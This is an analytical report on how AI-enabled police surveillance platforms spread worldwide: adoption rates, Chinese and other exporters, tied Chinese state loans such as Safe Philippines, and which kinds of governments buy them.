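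The average adoption lag was 47 years and the median was 35. In the version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010, the average is 45. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. For each decade later that a technology was invented, countries adopted it 4.3 years faster on average, and this acceleration began long before computers.

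By this standard, surveillance platforms spread quickly. The three curves in the table pass 98 countries, half the world's total, between 12 and 16 years after 2008. Personal computers and the internet took about as long, while all nineteenth-century technologies took much longer.

It is fairer to compare surveillance platforms with other technologies from the same period. Fink and colleagues extended the historical work to 31 technologies, adding mobile networks, solar and wind power and electric cars. They find that the lag is shorter for later inventions, roughly following ln(lag) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year − 1820). For a technology that appeared in 2008, the formula gives a lag of about 10 years. Half of Greitens's eighty adopters had platforms after seven or eight years, and half of all countries would have them after 12 to 16. Surveillance platforms therefore spread at about the pace the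 long-run trend predicts.

Both comparisons depend on counting from 2008, and the choice of starting date can change a lag by decades. For electric cars, for example, Fink and colleagues count from a 1973 General Motors prototype and get an average lag of 37 years, although their figures for electric cars in use begin only in 2010. For 4G, they count from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009 and get 2 years. Closed-circuit television, the earliest forerunner of today's surveillance systems, goes back to the 1940s, so counting from then would make their spread look extremely slow. Counting from 2008, when Greitens's data begin, is more like the treatment of 4G because a finished product was on the market at that point.

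On that basis, surveillance platforms spread more slowly than mobile networks. The average lags are 8 years for 2G, 7 for 3G and 2 for 4G, though each average is based on fewer than 45 countries. Mobile networks also need masts, cables and engineers, so the need for physical equipment doesn't explain the whole difference. One likely reason is that a telephone company can recover its costs from subscribers and reuse old masts for each new generation, while a police force depends on a public budget.

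Comin and Hobijn also found that differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for 18%. The two jointly account for another 11%, and the rest is unexplained. Technology therefore accounts for about three times as much of the variation as country does, which is a reason for caution in applying surveillance's r to another technology.

### The case against counting first adoptions

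Economists who study the spread of technology have largely moved away from counting first adoptions. They distinguish the "extensive margin", which is how many users have a technology, from the "intensive margin", which is how heavily each one uses it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once the measure includes intensity. It also found that countries differ about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in income per head, and a map of first adopters would leave out nearly all of that variation.

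Countries can also grow further apart in how intensively they use technologies even as arrival dates converge. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates arrival from intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. It treats each country's path as a common curve that shifts sideways if the technology arrives late and downwards if the country uses it less. Fink and colleagues use the same method and find that developing countries, once they have a technology, use it at about 53% of the intensity of advanced economies. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap in intensity was wider for newer inventions, even though they arrived with a shorter lag. If surveillance followed that pattern, it would be a mistake to infer from an adoption curve nearing its ceiling that countries were becoming alike.

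One reply is that first adoption measures something different but still useful to forecasters, the number of governments that possess a capability at all (the extensive margin). The logistic curve describes this margin reasonably well, as Comin and Hobijn accept, along with Fink and colleagues. Greitens's threshold also helps by screening out the most trivial purchases.

Some evidence also suggests that the gap in intensity of use matters less for recent digital technologies. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use 3G at 98% of advanced economies' intensity and 4G at 135%. This is only modest support, because they measure mobile networks by the number of people within range of a signal, which is closer to access than to use. A surveillance system can similarly cover a city without anyone monitoring the footage.

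Nobody has a yearly, country-by-country measure of how intensively police use these platforms. Camera totals are too unreliable, and a better measure, such as the number of searches officers run each day, would have to come from police forces that seldom publish even their contracts. Only the data on first adoption cover enough years to estimate a growth rate. The estimated r of about 0.4 therefore describes how fast governments acquired their first platform. Heavy, routine use probably spread more slowly.

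## Who sells surveillance systems, and how do they reach buyers?

China sells more surveillance AI abroad than any other country, but most recorded deals come from other exporters. In the data that Beraja and colleagues collected for 2008 to 2021, Chinese companies made 250 of the 1,636 deals (15%) and American companies made 215 (13%). Companies from 34 other countries made the rest, an average of about 34 deals per country. China also leads in smart city deals, the category closest to the police platforms that Greitens counted, with 158, followed by Germany with 124.

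China's lead over the United States is wider when we count customer countries instead of deals. Among the 100 largest economies, Chinese companies sold to 83 and American companies to 57. American companies made nearly as many deals, so they averaged more deals per customer country.

Feldstein's 2019 index, which lists suppliers by country, shows a similar breadth. Huawei supplied at least 50 countries, while all American companies together supplied 32. The largest supplier from outside China was NEC of Japan, with 14 countries, followed by IBM with 11. These smaller figures could easily be off by a few countries, because IPVM found errors in the index's supplier lists.

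### China's export advantage

A large economy exports a lot of everything, so China's first place does not prove any special strength in surveillance. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other "frontier technologies", such as robotics and genomics. For each pair of countries and each technology, they recorded whether the first country sold any of it to the second. They then fitted this equation:

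trade = β₀ + β₁·China + β₂·AI + β₃·(China × AI) + controls

"China" equals 1 if the exporter is China, and "AI" equals 1 if the technology is surveillance AI; both equal 0 otherwise. The coefficients measure differences in the probability of a trade link. β₁ compares China with other exporters in ordinary frontier technologies. β₂ compares surveillance AI with those technologies for exporters other than China. β₃ is the extra probability, beyond β₁ and β₂, when the exporter is China and the product is surveillance AI.

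β₁ came out close to zero, which means that China is an unremarkable exporter of other frontier technologies once the equation allows for the size of its economy. β₃ was 0.474. A Chinese trade link is thus 47 percentage points more likely in surveillance AI than in other frontier technologies, relative to the same comparison for other exporters. It would be easy to misread this as saying that China sells surveillance AI to more countries than it sells other advanced goods. In a separate regression on China's exports alone, links in surveillance AI were the rarer kind, presumably because China sells machinery and electronics almost everywhere.

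Every version of the equation controls for the GDP of both countries and the distance between them. Some versions also control for shared borders, trade agreements and colonial history; for a common language, legal system and religion; or for whether a country is landlocked or an island. β₃ stays between 0.461 and 0.475 across these versions, but falls to 0.383 if only smart city deals count as surveillance AI.

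The standard error, 0.030, makes the estimate look more precise than it is. China is the only country β₃ describes, so the coefficient also includes anything else peculiar to China that affects its sales of this one product. As a more convincing check, Beraja and colleagues reran the equation with each of the other exporters in China's place and found no other country with so large an advantage. The United States was more than ten points behind.

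The data on surveillance deals come from announcements, while the other figures come from customs data, so some of the 47 points may reflect publicity. The benchmark is also rough, since the customs categories that stand in for frontier technology include steam turbines. China's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Apart from state subsidies, the most likely source of Chinese companies' advantage in exporting surveillance systems is their business with the Chinese police. Police forces in China buy these systems in large numbers and give the companies that win contracts access to government data, including street video, on which to train their software. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that companies became more likely to export after winning such contracts. *China's Surveillance Ecosystem & The Global Spread Of Its Tools* (Jili, 2022) traces "safe city" surveillance systems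 to the Golden Shield, a programme that China's public security authorities launched in 1998 to digitise policing. When Huawei offered safe-city systems to foreign cities, it was therefore selling a product that already had a market in China.

Low prices are the other common explanation. The Perth USAsia Centre's *Surveillance for sale* says that Chinese companies often sell complete, ready-to-use systems at competitive prices, and CSIS lists affordability among Huawei's attractions. This is plausible, but the published contracts can't confirm it, because the median Chinese contract is slightly larger than the median for other sellers and the data do not show how many cameras or licences each contract bought.

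### Sales channels

The best-known channel is the sale of a whole platform to a city or national government. The customer is usually a ministry or a mayor, and the main contractor may be Huawei, ZTE or CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned defence electronics company that has worked on projects in several Latin American countries. Huawei varies its pitch by region, stressing extremism in the Middle East, crime in Latin America and data management in Europe.

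Because a platform is expensive and hard to judge from a brochure, Huawei relies on demonstrations. In 2017 it gave the French town of Valenciennes a showcase system with upgraded cameras and a command centre. According to the *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Feldstein cites, Huawei employees encouraged Ugandan security officials to visit Algiers and study its video surveillance system. Uganda later agreed to buy a similar one for $126 million. Each finished system can help sell the next, which is one way adoption could spread like an epidemic.

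Diplomacy and training also bring buyers and sellers together. The Philippine agreement was one of 29 that the two governments signed during a state visit by Xi Jinping. *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* (2024), by IRI, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad, describes training in surveillance technology by the Chinese companies Huawei, Hikvision and Meiya Pico. But buyers sometimes have to approach the seller first. An official at Thailand's interior ministry told Feldstein that China had not offered any AI and that "Thais have to ask."

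Ordinary cameras reach far more countries than platforms do, mostly through routine sales. The manufacturer sells to distributors, who sell to installers and shops, so a police station may get its cameras in much the same way as a supermarket. Hikvision's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) describes the company's foreign business as expanding from this kind of distribution into projects. By 2021 Hikvision had 66 sales branches and service offices abroad, and sales and service partners in 155 countries and regions. The trade publication Security Informed reports that more than 180 countries and regions contribute to its overseas revenue. If both figures are right, some of its sales come from places where it has no partner.

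*Global Locations of Hikvision & Dahua Surveillance Cameras*, by the privacy-software review site Top10VPN, identified 6.3 million camera networks using the two companies' hardware in 191 countries outside China. That is more than twice as many countries as Greitens found with Chinese police platforms. Vietnam and the United States account for a quarter of the networks. Chinese foreign policy is unlikely to explain the American networks, so ordinary commerce must explain much of this spread. DW's *China's surveillance tech* (2023) reports that Hikvision and Dahua held over a third of a world market worth about $35 billion in 2021. It also reports that tens of thousands of Hikvision devices were in use in Germany, some in police stations.

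The camera trade is probably also worth more than the platform trade. Hikvision (2026) reported overseas revenue of $3.8 billion for 2025, 29% of its total. That equals about 170 Chinese surveillance deals at the median price of $22.5 million, while Beraja and colleagues found 250 such deals over fourteen years. The comparison is loose, because Hikvision also sells alarms and door-entry systems, and many of its customers are private.

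Recognition software is often sold as part of a system under another company's name. Malaysian security forces, for example, made an agreement with the Chinese company Yitu to equip officers with body cameras that compare live images with a central database. A buyer may choose the software separately or accept the main contractor's choice. Greitens notes that nobody has systematic data on which company supplies each layer of a project. Counts of suppliers therefore favour the main contractor, which is named in the press release, and miss some of the companies that supply the recognition software.

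Building a country's telecoms network may make it easier to sell surveillance systems there later. A company that has built the mobile network already has engineers in the country and knows the officials, and its network can carry the video. Huawei had a large presence in the Philippines through the phone companies Smart and Globe, and had begun a safe city project in one district of Manila before it won the national contract. In Malta it had both a safe city partnership and a 5G project, but the surveillance deal there could equally have helped the network business. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since Huawei sells network equipment in so many countries that it would often have both kinds of business in the same place by chance.

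### Lock-in

Once a platform is running, its supplier has an advantage over rivals because the police have already connected their records to its software and trained their staff to use it. A new supplier would have to redo much of this work. CSIS warns that the high cost of replacing Huawei's equipment may lock in countries that adopt it.

The Philippine project was priced at close to $400 million. Suppose a rival could reuse the poles and cables and replace everything else for half that sum. If the rival's system cost $10 million a year less to run, the government would need 20 years to recover the $200 million, and the cameras would wear out well before then.

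A city replacing worn-out cameras pays little extra to change brands, so lock-in is probably weakest for cameras and strongest for the platform and its links to police databases.

Maintenance strengthens the supplier's position, because a system with thousands of outdoor devices always needs repairs. Feldstein notes that Huawei offers continuing help to set up, operate and manage its systems, which suits a police force without engineers but leaves it dependent on the company. Buyers of ordinary cameras are less dependent on the manufacturer. Hikvision lists 30 service points of its own outside China and more than 400 authorised service stations, so other firms do much of the repair work and could presumably learn to service a competitor's products.

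It is reasonable to expect cities to become locked in to their suppliers, but there is little data on this because nobody has measured how often cities change suppliers. Lock-in also seems to affect individual projects more than whole countries. While Huawei was working in Manila's Bonifacio district, IBM had smart city projects in Makati, Cebu and Davao. Governments with enough money often deliberately buy from several suppliers. Saudi Arabia, for example, has used Huawei for safe cities, NEC for face recognition cameras and the British arms company BAE for mass surveillance systems.

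### Few producers, many users

The trade data include 136 importing countries and only 36 exporting ones, so at least 100 countries bought surveillance AI without exporting any. Some of these may produce it for their own police, which trade data would not show. Even so, Peterson and Hoffman (2022) also conclude in Brookings' *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption* that many states have adopted these technologies but few have leading companies in the market.

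Buyers evidently did not need to know how to make the technology, and there is little sign that they later began making it. A city learns how to operate a command centre from a safe city project, but this helps little with designing recognition software.

China is the major exception. Jili reports that the Golden Shield relied on American and Canadian technology early on, but that by 2021 China was the largest exporter of surveillance systems. Few other countries could repeat this, because China had an enormous domestic market, police forces that paid for new products and a government determined to build the industry.

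Even China relies on some foreign technology for surveillance. Top10VPN's *China’s Surveillance State* found that technology from seven American companies, including IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, was still supporting surveillance inside China, and that Intel processors were probably in use for surveillance in Xinjiang. Because a country can lead the world in exporting complete systems while depending on foreign suppliers for important components, any count of "producers" has to specify whether it covers makers of complete systems, makers of components, or both.

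### Does China drive the spread?

According to IRI, the spread of Chinese surveillance technology helps Beijing pursue its policy goals, including making its surveillance-heavy form of social control seem normal. The Perth USAsia Centre argues that Chinese firms now dwarf their Western competitors in this trade. Jili takes a more moderate position, arguing that the Chinese state promotes these tools through diplomatic exchanges, police cooperation and training, but that the governments buying them have their own local aims.

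Feldstein (2020), in *When it Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge*, argues that companies from the United States, France, Britain, Germany, Spain and Israel are also important suppliers, including to repressive governments. The Canadian company Sandvine also sold Pakistan an $18.5 million system for monitoring internet traffic. Feldstein sees only limited signs of a Chinese grand strategy and considers China's sales more opportunistic than systematic. For the related market in hacking tools, Feldstein cites a 2016 Privacy International survey of 528 companies, more than 87% of which were based in OECD countries, mostly rich democracies.

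The two sides disagree about whether China dominates partly because they use different measures. Chinese companies were present in 63 of the 75 countries in Feldstein's 2019 index (84%), which someone could cite as evidence of dominance, although they appeared to be the main supplier in only 24 of the 75 (32%). A sceptic could instead cite their 15% share of the recorded deals.

It matters more to a forecaster how many countries would have gone without the technology if Chinese companies had not sold it. Feldstein thinks that many of the 24 countries where Chinese firms dominated supply could not otherwise have obtained advanced systems. They are mostly small economies, eight of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and the largest, South Africa, ranked 33rd in the world by GDP. In the other 51 countries, either a non-Chinese company was the main supplier or no single country's firms dominated, so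 most of these governments could probably have bought elsewhere, perhaps later or at a higher price. On these figures, which rest on the same imperfect supplier lists, Chinese supply was decisive for at most about a third of the countries that had AI surveillance in 2019.

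## How much did loans and state subsidies matter?

Chinese state loans have paid for some of Africa's largest police surveillance platforms, but nobody has shown how many governments would not have bought a platform without the loans. A government can also support surveillance companies or buy their systems for its own police. Both can lower a company's costs wherever it sells, while a loan helps only the buyer who takes it.

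### Help for producers at home

Beraja and colleagues list Chinese support for AI companies, including subsidies, tax incentives, government venture capital and programmes to train and recruit specialists. Carter and Carter add that Huawei receives large state subsidies. Neither estimates how much of the support goes to surveillance products. That would be hard to separate out, because a tax break for Huawei helps its phone business as well as its police platforms.

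Police contracts can have the same effect on exports as subsidies, though they are not usually called subsidies because the police are paying for something they want. Face recognition software is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Suppose it costs $50 million to develop. A company with only ten customers, all foreign, would have to recover $5 million from each. If contracts with the Chinese police have already covered the development cost, the company can charge each foreign customer $5 million less and still make a profit. The training data that come with these contracts are a further advantage.

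Economists call it a "home-market effect" when strong demand at home turns a country into an exporter of the same product. Chinese companies became more likely to export after winning police contracts, which fits this idea, though good companies may simply win more business of every kind. Beraja and colleagues point out that local police bought the technology partly in response to political unrest, which is unrelated to a supplier's quality. This only partly answers the objection, because unrest may explain when the police buy but not which company they choose. The effect is probably real, but we don't know how much it lowered prices or increased sales.

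### How a tied loan works

A tied loan is one that the borrower must spend on goods or services from the lender's country. The loan for Safe Philippines, a 12,000-camera system, is an unusually well-documented example.

In October 2016 the Philippine government signed a memorandum on financing with the state-owned Export-Import Bank of China. According to BRI Monitor's *The Safe Philippines Project*, only three companies could bid for the project, all recommended by the Chinese government. Two were disqualified, and the third, China International Telecommunication Construction Corporation, signed a $396.8 million contract in November 2018. Huawei was the equipment supplier.

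The loan came later. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer’s credit*, whose title transposes two digits, shows that the government applied in July 2019 for $337.3 million, or 85% of the contract price. It signed for $275.9 million (70%) in June 2021, after the plan had shrunk from 18 local governments to 16. The loan carried 2% interest over 20 years, with no principal due in the first seven.

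Such a loan contains a gift, because the borrower would normally pay more interest. The usual measure is the grant element:

grant element = 1 − (present value of all payments / amount lent)

The present value is the sum that would cover all the payments if the borrower invested it today at a chosen interest rate, called the discount rate. AidData puts the grant element at 41.5%, which is consistent with a discount rate of 7%. On that basis, about $114 million of the loan amounted to a gift, equivalent to 29% off the contract price. If the Philippines could have borrowed elsewhere at 4%, the grant element would be 20% and the saving would be 14% of the price.

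Limiting the competition can offset some or all of this gift. If an open tender would have produced the same system for $320 million, the government would be overpaying by $77 million. That is two thirds of the gift at a discount rate of 7% and more than all of it at 4%. In a statement published by the Senate of the Philippines, Senator Ralph Recto similarly criticised the project as "a tied loan and a donor-driven expenditure" with no independent appraisal.

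The government never built the system. *DILG scraps P20 billion Safe Philippine project* (Tupas, 2022) reported in May 2022 that the interior department had dropped it because the funding came late. Radio Free Asia's *Duterte aide* cites a planning agency document that gives late funding from Beijing as the reason. But the Philippine side was also slow. It applied for the loan eight months after signing the contract, and the planning agency did not certify until August 2020 that the interior department had met its conditions.

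DEPDev's *Annex 3-B Financial Performance of Ongoing NG Project Loans* (2023), a Philippine government list, shows that the loan took effect in August 2021, nine months before the department announced its decision. It marks the loan as "Cancelled", with no commitment remaining. AidData could not establish this and coded the project as still in implementation. A researcher who relied on that code, or on the 2018 agreement, would count a system that does not exist.

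In vendor financing, the seller or a state bank behind it provides the credit. Huawei gave Indonesia's state telephone company $300 million in credit this way, and CSIS describes a Huawei programme that African governments can use to finance smart cities. The buyer gets much the same benefit as from a tied loan, but the help may be harder for outsiders to see because a company can recover the cost of cheap credit by charging more for the equipment.

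### Borrowing in Africa

*Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026) reports a total of at least $2.1 billion for the 11 African countries surveyed by the Institute of Development Studies. *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (Inter Press Service, 2026) reports that at least $2 billion has already been spent. Nigeria ($470 million) and Mauritius ($456 million) make up 44% of the larger total, but both countries' figures are misleading as measures of recent spending on AI.

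Onyeagoro (2026) links the Nigerian figure to a national police communication system. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit* dates the system's $470 million contract with the Chinese company ZTE to August 2010. The contract covered about 2,000 cameras, a national telecommunications network, video conferencing, police databases and an emergency call system. AidData's description does not mention face recognition. The survey counts 10,000 smart cameras in Nigeria, so most of them probably came from other purchases.

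The figure for Mauritius covers 20 years of payments. L'Express' *Rapport de l’Audit- Safe City* (2021) reports that the police agreed to pay the telephone company Mauritius Telecom $410 million for cameras and a command centre and $46 million for radios over that period. The camera contract required $13 million in advance, $16.6 million a year for seven years and $21.6 million a year after that. If the annual fees began in 2018, only about $150 million of the $410 million was due by the end of 2025. The fees probably include interest and maintenance, so they are not comparable with a purchase price.

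China Eximbank financed both projects. It lent Nigeria $399.5 million, 85% of the price, at 2.5% interest over 20 years. ThePrint reports that it lent Mauritius Telecom $350 million for a project that went ahead without competitive bidding.

Ghana's financing looks similar. The Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks* reports that the second phase of Ghana's camera project used $200 million from China Eximbank and $35.5 million from Barclays Bank of Ghana. China Eximbank's share was again 85%, and the government seems to have borrowed the rest as well.

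The newest loan is for Guinea, where Shinn reports that China Eximbank is financing a surveillance system planned for eight cities. ADF Magazine puts the 13 March 2026 agreement at $56 million. Imedias' *Guinea Safe City* describes an earlier €50 million framework agreement, also with Chinese finance and Huawei doing the work. According to Semafor, the typical African package is a cheap loan tied to Hikvision cameras and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE.

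A loan to buy equipment does not cover the cost of running it. Nigeria's network sat idle for many years after completion because it was so expensive to operate and maintain, and vandals damaged it. At the end of 2020, Nigeria still owed $307 million on the loan. Cheap credit can therefore help a government acquire a system sooner without doing much to help the government use it.

### Were Chinese systems 30% cheaper?

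Carter and Carter write that Huawei's telecoms equipment is as much as 30% cheaper than its competitors', partly because of state subsidies and favourable China Eximbank loans. That figure is a maximum and concerns telecoms equipment, and lower wages or larger production runs could account for some of the gap, so it does not show that subsidies cut the price of surveillance systems by 30%.

A saving of 30% is still plausible for a buyer with a generous loan. By AidData's valuation, the Philippine loan was worth 29% of the contract price, so Huawei's system could have cost the government 29% less than a rival's at the same quoted price. A police force that buys Hikvision cameras from a local shop gets no such benefit.

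Published contracts vary too much to test the claim. Ghana's first phase cost $176 million for 800 cameras, or $220,000 per camera, while its second cost about $28,000 per camera. The Philippine contract cost $33,000 per camera. These contracts evidently covered much more than cameras, in different proportions, so a 30% price difference would be undetectable.

Competing bids for the same job would be better evidence, but tied loans usually prevent companies from other countries from bidding. The deals with the most generous credit are therefore the least likely to have a rival bid to compare.

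### Does Chinese aid predict purchases?

If cheap credit drove adoption, countries that receive more Chinese aid should buy more Chinese surveillance technology. Beraja and colleagues found no such link, while Carter and Carter found that aid predicts transfers from Huawei.

Beraja and colleagues tested whether a country's total aid from China raises the chance that China sells it any surveillance AI by more than it raises the chance for other frontier technologies. The estimated difference was 0.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of aid (a typical difference between countries), with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +10 points (coefficient 0.004, standard error 0.049). The estimate gives no sign of an extra effect on sales of surveillance AI, but it is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

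The definition of aid probably doesn't explain the lack of a link. A narrow measure would miss the Philippine loan, which AidData classes as closer to "other official flows" than to development assistance, but Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they tested these categories separately.

Carter and Carter instead tried to explain the value of Huawei's transfers to each country in each year. Transfers were larger to countries that received more Chinese aid that year, and to countries that were poorer or had more people.

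| | Beraja and colleagues | Carter and Carter |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether China sold the country any surveillance AI | Value of Huawei transfers each year, mostly for communications |
| Source of the outcome data | Company announcements and news | AidData's records of Chinese state finance |
| Years | 2008–2021 | 2000–2017 |
| Countries | 100 largest economies | Worldwide |

The source of the data alone may explain the disagreement. Suppose that half of 100 countries receive a lot of Chinese aid, and that 40 countries in each half buy surveillance systems from Chinese companies, so aid makes no difference to who buys. But 30 of the buyers in the high-aid half use Chinese state loans, compared with 5 in the other half. A dataset of all purchases would show no link with aid, while a dataset of state-financed projects would show a strong one. Carter and Carter's data cover state-financed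 projects, so they would show a link even if aid had no effect on adoption.

Beraja and colleagues' measure could miss a real effect. It records only whether any sale took place, and Chinese companies had sold to 83 of the 100 economies. A loan that turned a small trial into a national platform would not change the result. The sample also leaves out the smallest economies, where cheap credit might matter most. Mauritius and Guinea are almost certainly among those left out.

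The two results are therefore compatible. Chinese aid may accompany large, state-financed Huawei projects but have little effect on whether a country buys any surveillance AI. Beraja and colleagues' result is more relevant for counting adopters because their data cover surveillance specifically and include ordinary commercial sales.

Neither study isolates the effect of a subsidy. Total aid includes money for roads and hospitals, and China does not distribute it at random. A government on good terms with Beijing may receive more aid and also prefer Huawei, without the aid causing the purchase. Carter and Carter use aid as a sign of an existing relationship with China's ruling party, but they measure aid in the same year as the transfer, so one state visit could produce both the aid and the transfer.

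The bias can also run the other way. If aid goes mainly to poor countries with little to spend on police technology, a comparison could hide a real effect of cheap credit. Comparisons between buyers also don't reveal help that reaches all of them, such as a subsidy to Huawei that lowers its prices everywhere. Beraja and colleagues say they cannot use their data to test directly whether China subsidises exports to autocracies.

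### Evidence from refused loans and changes in lending

A better test would compare governments that wanted the same kind of system but differed in whether they got a loan. Suppose 20 governments apply and China Eximbank lends to 10. Five years later, 9 of the 10 borrowers have a system, but so do 6 of the 10 governments the bank refused. The loans then explain about three adoptions, although counting funded projects would credit them with nine. The comparison is fair only if the bank refused for reasons unrelated to the projects' chances of success, such as a shortage of funds.

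Records of unsuccessful applications exist for other kinds of project. Inquirer's *PH scraps China loan deals for Duterte rail projects* reports that China had not approved railway loans the Philippines applied for in 2021 and 2022. In May 2022, the Philippine finance department told China Eximbank to treat the applications as withdrawn if the bank did not act by the end of the month. A list of similar cases for police platforms would be more useful than another comparison of total aid.

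Safe Philippines is one such case. The government gave up the project when the loan money came late, rather than pay for it another way. It did have some money of its own, as Recto complained that it had set aside 7 billion pesos, about a third of the budget, before the contract existed. Giving up the project anyway suggests that the loan mattered. But senators had objected to Huawei on security grounds and the government was about to leave office, so the project might have failed even if the loan had come on time.

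Sudden changes in Chinese lending could provide evidence from many countries at once. Carter and Carter describe a push after the 2009 financial crisis, when China encouraged construction abroad to create demand for its own goods. Another came with the expansion of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and 36% of Huawei's transfers to sub-Saharan Africa between 2000 and 2017 date from 2014 and 2015. Since these pushes began in China, they did not depend entirely on what African police forces wanted. Researchers could use them to estimate the effect of lending:

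effect of lending = change in adoption among usual borrowers − change in adoption among other countries

The subtraction removes trends that affect both groups, such as falling camera prices. The result would still be misleading if something else changed for the borrowers at the same time, such as a rise in crime.

The African slowdown after 2019 is a rough version of this test, because China was cutting back its digital lending at the time. Demand was also weakening, however, and without a comparison group we can't separate the two causes.

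Other evidence points to demand from the buyers. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest, while Chinese investment in their infrastructure did not rise in those years. At least some purchases therefore seem to follow unrest in the buying country more closely than Chinese funding.

A forecaster can reasonably assume that loans have a small effect on how many countries ever buy surveillance AI, since many of China's customers can pay without them. Loans probably had a larger effect on how soon poorer countries bought a full platform and how big it was. Nobody has measured that effect well enough to say how much of the growth rate of 0.4 a year came from loans.

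## Which governments buy?

A country's political system is a poor predictor of whether its government will buy AI surveillance, but a better predictor of whether the seller will be Chinese. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies of demand comes from mixing up these two questions.

### Democracies and autocracies

Feldstein's index for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) covers suppliers from every country. Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies, 37% of closed autocracies and 41% of the countries in between. He concluded that regime type is a poor predictor and that military spending is a better one. Of the 50 biggest military spenders, 40 (80%) had AI surveillance, compared with 35 of the other 126 countries (28%). But total military spending largely reflects the size of the economy, so this may only show that countries with larger economies buy more technology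 of every kind.

The trade data support the same conclusion. Beraja and colleagues classify countries that score at least 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, as mature democracies, and all others as autocracies or weak democracies.

| Average deals per country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies (48) | Autocracies and weak democracies (52) |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
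| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much as the other group, partly because their economies are typically about three times as large. China supplied 9% of their deals and 26% of the other group's. The gap in Chinese deals is 0.6 per country, only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.5, so these averages alone would not establish that Chinese companies sell more to autocracies.

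### China's tilt towards autocracies

Beraja and colleagues get a clearer answer by again using other frontier technologies as a benchmark. Looking only at China's exports, they calculate how much more likely China is to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. They then subtract the same difference for the benchmark technologies, which removes the effect of anything that makes China trade more with autocracies in general.

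Suppose China sells surveillance AI to 60% of mature democracies and 82% of other countries, but sells robots to 95% of each group. The gap between the groups is 22 points for surveillance AI and zero for robots, so the tilt is 22 points.

The paper's estimate, which adjusts for the buyer's GDP and distance from China, is also 22 percentage points. (The text incorrectly calls this a 22% increase.) The standard error is 10 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 42. The tilt is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. It is 24 points for smart city deals alone and 17 points for deals up to 2017, though the 2017 estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. No other exporter has so large a tilt, and none of China's other frontier exports shows one.

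For American exports, the estimated tilt is −1.5 points, with an interval from about −17 to 14. This is no evidence of a tilt, but the interval is too wide to rule one out. A direct comparison gives stronger evidence that the two countries differ, with China's tilt 32 points above the American one and a standard error of 10. American exports also changed over time. Deals up to 2017 leaned towards mature democracies by 23 points, so later deals must have gone more often to other countries for the overall estimate to be near zero.

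Across all exporters, the tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies shrinks to 3.3 points. This tilt is relative to other frontier technologies, which these governments are 3.8 points less likely than mature democracies to buy from any given exporter. For surveillance AI, they are only 0.5 points less likely to buy (−3.8 + 3.3 = −0.5). This fits Feldstein's finding that regime type hardly matters when all suppliers are included.

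Greitens's data are harder to reconcile with the evidence that Chinese surveillance technology goes disproportionately to less democratic countries. They also cover only Chinese technology, yet they show relatively little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its adoption of a police platform. Free countries such as France and Germany have such projects, as do Laos and Saudi Arabia. The statistics behind this finding are unpublished, so nobody outside the project can tell how weak the correlation is. A tilt of 5 or 10 points toward less democratic countries, which is within the range that Beraja and colleagues estimate, could easily go undetected in a simple correlation across countries.

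### Crime and ties with China

Greitens found that countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms. Officials in Kenya, Ecuador and Myanmar have said they want the technology to control crime and attract investment. The Philippine agreement aimed to cut crime by 15% and improve police response times by 25%. Officials have an obvious reason to talk about crime whatever their real motive, but Greitens's finding on crime rates does not rely on their statements.

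The crime link also makes the weak role of regime type less surprising, because mayors in democracies and autocracies may want the same product for the same reason. The buyer is often a mayor, a provincial governor or the head of a public safety department, not a president or a foreign minister. These officials care about crime, tourism and jobs, and some need results before an election. Greitens notes that China's closed, off-the-shelf systems are quicker to get running than the open systems the United States prefers, even if they are harder to adapt later.

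*China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration* (Greitens 2025), testimony to a US congressional commission, puts more weight on relations with Beijing. It cites a working paper by Greitens and Edward Goldring in which the strongest predictor of whether a country receives Chinese surveillance technology is whether it has a "strategic partnership" with China, and at what level. China uses this label for its closer diplomatic relationships, such as the "comprehensive strategic partnership" it has had with Iran since 2016.

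Partnerships are convenient for forecasters because governments announce them. They are less useful for explaining purchases because, like aid, they may only be a sign of good relations with Beijing. The testimony describes some buyers as authoritarian leaders who want help staying in power, and others as governments that want less violent crime and find China's help available, quick and affordable. A partnership could make a sale easier in either case.

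The trade data give little support to the idea that autocracies bought first and other governments followed. China's tilt toward autocracies was, if anything, smaller before 2018 than over the whole period. The testimony might suggest otherwise, since it also names North Korea, Iran and Russia among the earliest adopters. But North Korea is an odd example, because Huawei helped to build a mobile phone network there in 2008 that the state could monitor, not a police platform.

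### Income and population

CSIS profiled the places that signed Huawei's 73 safe city agreements. Countries that Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free" account for 71% of the agreements, as do middle-income countries. Asia accounts for 37% and sub-Saharan Africa for 22%. CSIS concludes that income appears to predict adoption about as well as freedom does.

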